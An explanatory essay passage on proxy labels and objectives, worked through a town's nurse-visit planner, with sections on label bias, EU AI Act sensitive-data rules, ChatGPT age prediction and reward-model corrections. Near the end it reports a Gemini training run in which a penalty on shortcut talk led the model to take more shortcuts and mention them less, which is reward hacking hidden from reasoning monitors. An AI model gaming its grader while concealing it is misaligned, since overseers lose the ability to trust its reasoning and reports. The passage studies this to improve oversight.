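Once the town knows that its system doesn't detect isolation, it could add a question about company to the intake form, give conversation its own code and train the model again. But if the training label is wrong, adding a true and informative fact can make the model's decisions worse. Many statisticians would encourage adding the feature because an informative input should improve the predictions and training should ignore a useless one, but this reasoning assumes that the label is right.

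### When a true fact makes the predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give a rule for leaving a feature out. The town should exclude a feature if it correlates with the label and with the true outcome in opposite directions, given the model's other inputs.

Their main example is an American judge deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know about future crime, but the risk score predicts future arrests, because nobody has a record of the crimes that police never hear about. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If crime is about equally common in both neighbourhoods, that person probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to be arrested three times there. They will probably commit fewer in future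 too, but are more likely to be arrested again. So a model trained on arrests raises their score if it is given their address, even though the score should go down.

The paper includes a simple simulation in which every quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and a person's behaviour in one period has a correlation of 0.4 with their behaviour in the next. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, these settings imply that a model trained on arrests will settle on

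score = 0.08 × past arrests + 0.37 × policing,

while the best prediction of future behaviour is

0.19 × past arrests − 0.08 × policing.

The model with both inputs predicts behaviour with a mean squared error of 1.14. Without the neighbourhood the error is 0.98, and assuming that everyone is average gives 1.00, so adding the neighbourhood leaves the judge worse off than having no model. The developers could easily miss this, because the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests (an error of 0.84 instead of 0.95).

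A feature can do harm even when both correlations have the same sign. Let *c* be the weight a feature gets when the model predicts the label, and *w* the weight it would get in predicting the true outcome. If the score is linear in the feature, the paper's theorem implies that adding it changes the mean squared error by

*v* × *c* × (*c* − 2*w*),

where *v* is the part of the feature's variance that the other inputs don't explain. For a positive *c*, the feature therefore does harm whenever *w* is less than half of *c*. If the label's errors are independent of all the inputs, *w* equals *c* and the usual advice to include everything is correct.

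The rule applies to the town's old label, hospital admissions. In the earlier example, isolated residents had five health crises a year and other residents had four, but only three of the five reached hospital. If half the residents are isolated, a model without that feature predicts 3.5 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 1.25 against actual crises. Adding isolation raises the error to 2 and moves isolated people to the bottom of the list. The town should therefore leave isolation out while it trains on admissions, and add it back once it trains on the measured benefit of a visit. If the team remembers only that isolation made the model worse, it may never try the feature again.

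### Two case studies of leaving features out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the rule on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. One used the person's age, the number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The other left out the district. The researchers had no record of offending, so they simulated it, using a number ρ for the relation between district and future offending among people of the same age and record. In the simulation, a 30-year-old with two past arrests who is arrested in an ordinary district has a 43% chance of offending again. If ρ is −0.5, the chance is 31% for someone of the same age and record arrested in a heavily policed district.

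The smaller model was better at identifying future offenders whenever ρ was negative, and the larger one was better once ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody knows ρ, so this result doesn't establish which model a court should use, only what the court would have to believe about ρ to justify either one. The paper cites a study that measured driving speeds from mobile phones and found that speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how much people sped. That supports the idea that policing affects records, but a court could still think that crime differs enough between districts to make ρ positive.

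The second case study has better evidence about the true outcome. It used the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released after finding that a cost label understated Black patients' illness. Both new models learned to predict the next year's cost. The larger had 150 predictors and the smaller had 128, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race. The researchers then counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and selected more Black patients.

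The comparison removed all 22 predictors together, so it can't show which of them caused the harm. A count of diagnosed diseases shares some of the cost label's weaknesses, since it depends on who sees a doctor. Leaving features out is a weaker remedy than changing the label, because the smaller model was still trained to predict spending, which is the cause of the problem.

Where that isn't possible, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show whether a model does better with or without a particular feature. The town could use the few hundred residents whose benefit from visits it has already measured. Without such a sample, it should be most careful about features with no direct bearing on need, such as postcode or past spending.

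### Counting everything at the wrong rate

Suppose the town now has a sound label and adds conversation to the planner's objective. This changes the objective from a subset proxy to a tradeoff proxy, which increases with every feature that matters, but possibly with the wrong rates of tradeoff between them.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares the meals. The agent has accurate data on the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and its objective rises with both. Expensive ingredients please the customers but leave money for fewer meals. An outcome is efficient if the agent can't increase one feature without reducing the other. The efficient outcomes form a frontier that runs from a few excellent meals to many bad ones.

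Any objective that rises with both features will push the agent to this frontier, because anywhere else it could improve one feature without reducing the other. But the agent could end up anywhere on the frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible outcomes are bounded, every point on the frontier is optimal for some tradeoff proxy, including the point people like least. The restaurant could therefore serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

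The nurses' schedule shows how small the error can be. In the earlier calculation, a nurse had 300 minutes a day, and each visit included 40 minutes of medical work worth 4 and 20 minutes of conversation. Suppose the conversation is really worth 3, but the town enters 1.9. Five visits with conversation then score 29.5, while seven and a half without it score 30. The planner removes all the conversation, and the true total falls from 35 to 30. If the town had entered 2.1, still well below the true value, the planner would have kept all the conversation.

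The planner switches between extremes because its objective gives the same weight to the twentieth minute of conversation as to the first. If each extra minute added less value, as is probably true for Joan, the planner could choose something in between. So the shape of the objective can matter as much as which features it includes.

The theorem shows that bad tradeoff proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that to estimate that likelihood, we would need to know how probable each possible objective is. Another of their theorems covers objectives that have passed a strict test of agreement with human values. The proof takes the human values and adds a narrow spike at the worst state. They admit that the resulting objective isn't particularly natural.

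The theorem is also reassuring when people would find every efficient outcome acceptable, because no tradeoff proxy can then lead the system to an unacceptable one. The town could therefore start by finding the worst efficient schedule, which is easier than agreeing on exact weights. Without any rules, that schedule is worth 30. If the town requires ten minutes of conversation per visit, a nurse can make six visits worth 5.5 each, so the worst efficient schedule is worth 33.

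### Reasons to keep a system ignorant

People sometimes have good reason to withhold a feature that would improve a system's decisions. Joan might not want the town to know that she is lonely. A list of older people who live alone and rarely see anyone would also help a burglar or a telephone fraudster, which would put everyone on it at risk, including those who never get a visit.

Impartiality is another reason to withhold a feature. Examiners often mark papers without names because they don't trust themselves to ignore a name once they have seen it. Language models may need the same precaution, because they didn't reliably ignore morally irrelevant context when Shaw and colleagues told them to. Removing the information is safer, as long as the other inputs don't reveal it.

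A German government ethics commission applied a similar principle to self-driving cars in 2017. Its rule for unavoidable accidents prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though the commission accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A car that steered towards an old man to spare a child would break this rule. The commission held that a machine shouldn't rank people's lives by such features, though many people would want the car to spare the child.

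The rule restricts how a car chooses between people, so it still allows the car to recognise children. Children are more likely to run into the road, and a car that can't tell them from adults may brake too late. Testers also need to know the ages of the people in their images to find out whether the detector misses children more often than adults. A developer can keep age in the detector and the test data but remove it from the software that chooses between collisions.

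A general objection to withholding sensitive data is that nobody can find a bias without it. The American care-management product in Obermeyer and colleagues' study didn't use race but still disadvantaged Black patients, and the researchers could show this only because they knew each patient's race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* examines the same problem and also relies on recorded race, which it uses to compare how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Its measure differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients among those selected by predicted total cost, but didn't differ significantly among those selected by predicted chronic conditions.

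Both sides can have most of what they want if the town keeps two files. The ranking model receives the one without the sensitive data, and a few auditors use the other to check the results. The sensitive data could still leak, but it can affect Joan's place on the list only through a correction the auditors have justified.

### What European law allows

European law takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop them, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as the town. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

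The permission covers what EU law calls special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. An organisation may use them only where this is strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
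- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why no others would have worked.

Deployers, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk, must also be looking for a bias that is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation gives the example of a risk-scoring tool for permit applications, which could exclude some groups from public services. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had called for strict limits, the National Law Review reported.

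Article 4a lets these organisations look for bias but "does not create any obligation" to do so. Another article will require providers of high-risk systems to look for it, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the deadlines for many of these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. Until then, a town that wants to check its model can legally do so, but Article 4a doesn't require reluctant towns to check.

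The conditions protect residents but make some audits harder. The town can't simply send the sensitive file to outside researchers. It also has to delete the data once it has corrected a bias, so it may need to collect them again a year later to check whether the bias has returned.

### Guessing who is under 18

Developers sometimes add detection to protect a particular group. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals OpenAI uses, including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. A prediction can override the date of birth someone entered and can change later.

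Accounts that the system places under 18 get a version with less violent content, no sexual or romantic role-play and less material about extreme dieting. OpenAI has called this version ChatGPT for Teens since August (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*) and applies it to every under-18 user it can detect. It also applies this version when the system isn't confident about someone's age.

All these signals are proxies for age, so the system will misjudge some teenagers and some adults. OpenAI's launch post gives no error rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system places 90 of them in the teen version, along with 90 of the 900 adults. If OpenAI lowers the threshold for flagging a user as under 18, the system might place five more teenagers there, but also 90 more adults.

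That could be a reasonable trade-off, because an adult loses some content for a while and a teenager might come to serious harm. But the burden falls on adults whose habits happen to resemble a teenager's. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck in the teen version and worried about what they would have to reveal to get out.

To restore full access, adults placed in the teen version have to send a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country, to the verification company Persona. OpenAI's help page says that Persona deletes the image within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling this a "privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". An adult who has no ID and doesn't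 want to send a selfie may have to stay in the teen version.

OpenAI is also more likely to hear about one kind of error than the other. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version gets a notice and has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old in the adult version may be happy with the mistake. If OpenAI judged the system by complaints, it would mostly see the wrongly restricted adults and would be tempted to flag fewer people. To measure the other error, it would need a sample of users whose ages it knew from another source.

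Identifying a user as a teenager also does no good unless the safeguards that follow work. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, the child-safety group Fowler works with. Testers used accounts linked to a parent, and one posed as a 13-year-old. They talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the parent. Some of the other safeguards worked. OpenAI disputes the method, saying that a link to a parent's account takes hours to become active, according to the Korean news report *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다* (송, 2026). Repeating the tests on accounts linked a week earlier would show how much this delay affected the results.

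Some protections don't require knowing a user's age. Someone thinking about self-harm needs help whether they are 13 or 40, so a chatbot can offer it in either case. Age prediction is worth its drawbacks only where a chatbot should treat teenagers and adults differently.

### Protecting a value without adding it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorems predict that optimisation drives values left out of the objective to their minimums, also studied ways to prevent this. Their content recommender can serve as a test case. In the earlier calculation, revenue and quality started at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The total fell to 14.1 when the objective included only revenue and quality.

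One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything the objective leaves out. Any gain in revenue or quality is then real, because nothing else has changed. The recommender uses up its spare resources and then stops, at a total of 19.5. However, the system has to hold constant many things that nobody has listed. The town can forbid the planner to shorten visits, for example, but it doesn't know how to keep a nurse's patience from changing.

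Another remedy lets the system make trades but changes its objective at regular reviews. At each review, the designers work out how much value a small increase in each feature would add per unit of resources, a ratio that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call its sensitivity. The designers then include the features with the highest sensitivities in the objective. At the start, resources spent on revenue or quality add three times as much value as resources spent on diversity or well-being. The difference shrinks as the system shifts resources, and disappears when all four features are at 5. If the designers stop the system there, the total is 20, the highest possible.

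This works only if the system doesn't waste the resources it frees. Otherwise, it could cut well-being drastically for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review. The system must also change things slowly compared with the time between reviews, and must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective. The designers need to know the state of all four features. If they look only at revenue and quality, they will see both rising and have no reason to stop.

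Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each review, the designers include the most and least sensitive features and hold everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state, assuming that each further increase in a feature benefits people no more than the last and uses at least as many resources.

A developer can also limit how hard the system optimises. Cross and colleagues recommend considering quantilizers, a design proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of the options. Suppose the town generates 1,000 schedules a day of the kind its staff would normally draw up, and one in 10,000 such schedules is disastrous in a way the score doesn't reveal. If disastrous schedules get the highest scores, a planner that always takes the best one will choose a disaster on about one day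 in ten. A planner that picks at random from the top tenth will do so on at most one day in a thousand.

The drawback is that the town usually gets a slightly lower-scoring schedule. The method also depends on where the options come from. If the staff's usual schedules already leave no time for conversation, choosing among them at random won't add any.

### What an answer is worth

The town can also ask someone. A nurse could telephone each resident before the planner decides, and the visit example gives a way to work out what the call is worth. Isolated people gain 10 from a visit, others lose 4, and a fraction *p* of the people with Joan's record are isolated. If the town knew who was isolated, it would visit only them and gain an average of 10*p* per person. Without that knowledge, it gets the better of 14*p* − 4 and 0. The difference is the most an answer can be worth:

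- 10*p* if *p* is below 2/7, when the town would otherwise visit nobody
- 4(1 − *p*) if *p* is above 2/7, when it would otherwise visit everybody

Knowing who benefits raises the average from 3 to 5 when half the people are isolated, and from 0 to 2 when one in five is. The answer is therefore worth up to 2 per person in both towns. In the first town, the gain comes from sparing people like Peter an unwelcome visit, and in the second, from finding people like Joan who would benefit from one.

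An answer is worth the most, almost 2.9, at *p* = 2/7, where the town is least sure what to do. It is worth little when nearly everyone or nearly no one in the group is isolated. If the burden of a call, including the resident's time, is equivalent to 0.5, the town should call people in any group where *p* is between 5% and 87.5%, and can decide without asking in the rest.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose 80% of isolated people say on the phone that they are isolated, and the rest don't, perhaps because some are too proud. Suppose also that 10% of people who aren't isolated say they are. The call is then worth only 0.8 at even odds, but still about 1.3 if one person in five is isolated. Wrong answers do more damage in the first town because it already visits everyone, so each isolated person who says "I'm fine" loses a visit.

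Asking a person helps only if they know something the system doesn't and are willing to disagree with it. A manager who has only the two identical files can't tell Joan from Peter either. Doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could override the risk scores but changed little. The answer can also be mistaken. In Austin, a Waymo car sent a remote worker the right question about a school bus, but the worker answered incorrectly. The town should therefore check a sample of answers against a home visit, just as it would test a sensor.

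Asking can also settle part of the disagreement about privacy. The nurse can ask Joan whether she would like someone to come round on Thursday, rather than whether she is lonely. The town can then decide without recording that she is isolated, and Joan chooses how much to explain. Some people who would benefit will say no, but they might also have refused to tick a box marked "isolated".

### Choosing a remedy

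The town can use this table for each feature it finds missing. Several rows may apply at once.

| What the town finds | What to do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The label is sound and people accept the use of the feature | Add it to the inputs, and to the objective if it matters in itself | How bad is the worst efficient outcome if the weights are wrong? |
| The feature correlates with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions | Leave it out and work on the label | Has the label improved enough to put the feature back? |
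| Nobody has measured the true outcome | Measure it for a sample, and meanwhile avoid features with no direct bearing on need | Do predictions of the true outcome improve when the feature is included? |
| The feature should not influence the decision | Withhold it from the decision, and keep it separately for audits where the law allows | Can the auditors still compare the groups? |
| The feature identifies people who need protection | Detect it only where those people should get different treatment | Who bears each kind of error, and which errors will nobody report? |
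| The feature matters but nobody can measure it well | Hold constant what it depends on, review the objective regularly or limit optimisation | Do reviewers see anything besides the score? |
| Someone can tell who would benefit | Ask, if the answer is worth more than the call costs | How often is the answer wrong, and who loses when it is? |

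## Checking that a repair has not moved the problem elsewhere

Suppose the town trains a chatbot for its helpline and finds that the reward model scores long answers higher, perhaps only because correct answers tend to be longer. The town subtracts points for length, confirms on a set of test answers that length no longer affects the score, and retrains the chatbot. The answers get shorter, but their content also changes. The old chatbot said that the clinic was probably closed on Sundays and that callers should ring to check. The new one says it is open, with no caveat.

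Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where developers correct a reward model's reliance on one unwanted feature, and training then pushes the system towards another feature that correlates with the first.

### Why the test set misses it

A typical correction begins with a set of test answers. The developer estimates the weight *g* that the reward model gives to length on those answers, alongside its weights on other named features, and then subtracts length's contribution:

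corrected score = score − *g* × length.

On the test answers, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The correction can't fail this check, because the developer calculated *g* from the same answers.

Training then changes the answers. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

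(its probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β).

The result depends on which answers the starting model tends to give and which features occur together in them. The test answers may have come from a source other than that model.

Lamparth and colleagues work through a simple case, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose answers have three features: length, confidence and correctness. People care only about correctness, but the reward model gives each feature a weight of 1. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging takes words, and 0.4 with correctness. Confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. If every feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, and β is 1, training raises each feature's average by that feature's own weight plus the weight of each other feature multiplied by its correlation with the first.

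With the original reward, length rises by 0.9, confidence by 0.5 and correctness by 1.4. With the corrected reward, length falls by 0.1, while confidence and correctness both rise by 1. The correction therefore doubles the rise in confidence and leaves the answers less correct than under the original reward, although it did not change the weight on either. Rewarding length had indirectly rewarded hedging and some correct detail, and the correction removed both incentives.

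### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by comparing a system trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether true quality went up or down, and whether the average changed for any unwanted feature other than the one the developer was trying to fix.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
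|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success, where the gain outweighs a new fault |
| Stayed the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction will help. Or the feature may have carried real information, as length does when a complete answer has to be long, in which case a smaller correction generally won't recover what was lost. The result can also depend on the test set, since a correction estimated from people's ratings may work even when one estimated from an AI judge's ratings does not.

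The second comparison counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also made answers less flattering would count as a contaminated success. That seems too strict. The comparison is also too lenient, because it uses only averages. If half the answers became more confident and half became less confident, the average might not change.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

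To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 using reinforcement learning and a separate reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, and trained the model four times at each penalty level.

As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its stated confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones less well, scoring 0.65, down from 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

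Training without the penalty did not change confidence or open-question accuracy, so the penalty was responsible, not reinforcement learning in general. It is less clear how the penalty lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and shorter answers may have left the model less room to work things out. The classification requires only that the new fault and the loss of quality both occur, not that the fault causes the loss. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have called the penalty a success.

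The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and its penalties were fixed amounts not estimated from data. More careful corrections might do less harm.

It is also hard to predict which feature will change. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the post. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery, because tactful disagreement takes more words. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on flattery. Developers can use such a correlation to decide what to monitor, but not to determine what training will change.

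### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on five reward models. They had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, rather than training a new system.

One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve relating score to length and subtracts it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different questions, but choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On a set of school maths problems, all five reward models gave higher scores to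 longer answers, and the same four did so more strongly than before.

The effect on quality was mixed. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. The second correction, from a team that included Lamparth, improved quality on four of the five reward models.

In a survey of 30 published works on such corrections, these two were among five for which true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others found that the retrained system had improved, but didn't report the effect on a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the retrained system had improved. Some of the 30 may well have succeeded, but none provided the evidence needed to certify it. Penalising length is likely to discourage hedging, yet none of the works measured the retrained system's confidence.

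### What a fixed test set can and can't establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from a fixed test set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. Making the test set bigger or better therefore would not solve the problem.

In the proof, only the starting model changes, while the test set, the reward model, the correction and β stay the same. The numbers from the earlier example illustrate this, and the last two columns give the effect of the correction.

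| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |

Each row describes a different starting model. The test answers are the same in all four, so every score calculated from them is the same too.

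The theorem uses bell curves and simple sums to show that such cases exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes that the test answers don't change with the starting model. A tester who used the starting model's own answers would see the correlations in the table. By the formula above, training only changes how often each of those answers appears, so the tester could in principle predict the result from a large enough sample. Most benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers instead. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model with the best benchmark score produced the weakest chatbot.

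A second theorem gives conditions under which a tester can tell the four results apart. The tester needs the outputs of two trained systems, one for each version of the reward, along with the true quality of those outputs and a list of the unwanted features. The theorem also assumes that scores and features stay within limits, that no feature is an exact combination of the others, and that nearly every test answer has a possible alternative that differs in only one of the listed features. This last assumption can fail for features that count things, because a five-word answer cannot contain ten bullet points.

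The proof is short because the results are defined by the quantities the tester has measured. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and decide what belongs on the list. The theorem also describes a system that has reached the best policy for its reward, while real training usually stops earlier. Correcting several features at once doesn't avoid these problems, because a developer who checks the combined correction only on the test set has the same blind spot.

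### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

A penalty can also change what a model reveals about its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour itself. Google published an example in October 2026 alongside its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work.

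According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning over the course of training. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

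If those signs give a fair count, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The model did not mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with 46 of the 126. The number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore reduced talk about shortcuts much more than it reduced the open shortcuts themselves.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a good grade.

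Lamparth and colleagues' theory concerns features of an answer, so it doesn't fit this case exactly, but the lesson for a tester is similar. The penalty made the model's reasoning less reliable evidence of its conduct. The town would have the same problem if it penalised nurses for writing "visit cut short" in their notes. Nurses would soon write this less often, and the town would need to time the visits to find out whether they had become longer.

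### A protocol for checking a repair

Before retraining its helpline chatbot, the town should write down which features it will track and how large a change in each would matter, since averages always vary a little between training runs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. A helpline should add some features of its own, such as how often the chatbot refers callers to a nurse. False alarms become more likely as the list grows. If the town tests ten unrelated features at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has, so it should repeat the runs before acting on an unexpected change.

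The town then trains two chatbots from the same starting model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, and gives both the same questions. Comparing the corrected chatbot with the one already in use could mislead, since the two may differ in other ways. For a first check that takes less computation, the town can have the starting model write 50 answers to each question and compare the answers that each version of the reward scores highest. Features that differ between the two sets of top-scoring answers are likely to differ after training as well, though training can change a chatbot's answers more than selecting from 50 does.

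Someone has to check true quality without using either reward. The town knows the right answer to some questions, such as the clinic's opening hours. For the rest, it needs people with the full record and plenty of time to judge the answers. The test should use questions that callers ask, in their own words, because multiple-choice questions did not reveal the damage in the Llama experiment. About 170 questions for each chatbot would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 56% to 41%, but detecting a fall to 51% with the same chance would take nearly 1,600. The town should also train each version several times, because asking more questions won't average out the differences between training runs.

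If quality falls and no other tracked feature has changed, the town can try half the correction. If quality then improves, that would suggest the full correction subtracted too much. The town should also compare the overall spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a change in scale alters how strongly training affects everything else.

Finally, the town should repeat the comparison with a second starting model, preferably from a different developer, because the choice of starting model alone can determine whether a correction succeeds. A correction that works with both may still fail with a third, so the town should run the check again whenever it replaces the underlying model.

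The same approach works for repairs that don't involve a reward model. If the town requires ten minutes of conversation at every visit, it can have the planner draw up a month of schedules with the rule and a month without it. The town should then compare the nurses' breaks, travel time and the number of residents who get no visit, as well as the minutes of conversation.

### Features nobody thought to track

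As Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, even a careful test under this protocol can only rule out substitution among the features it measures. The corrected chatbot might be brief, accurate and suitably modest, but no longer ask callers how they are. It would still pass if nobody had listed that question as a feature to measure.

One way to look for such changes is to show people pairs of answers from the two chatbots, without the list, and ask what is different. Nurses and regular callers are more likely than the developers to notice that the chatbot has stopped asking how people are.

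In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate part of the search. They train a language model to read two answers and suggest, in ordinary words, which behaviour might have earned one a higher score. To test a suggestion, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. They then train the model further to prefer passing suggestions to failing ones.

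For one reward model, this extra training raised the share of suggestions that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. No version of the explainer reached 50% on any of the three reward models studied, so it works better as a source of ideas than as a complete list. Someone must also decide which of the behaviours it finds are faults, because a reward model may favour an answer for a good reason.

The explainer also needs two answers that differ in the relevant way. If the helpline chatbot has never asked a caller whether anyone is with them, the explainer will have no such pair to compare.
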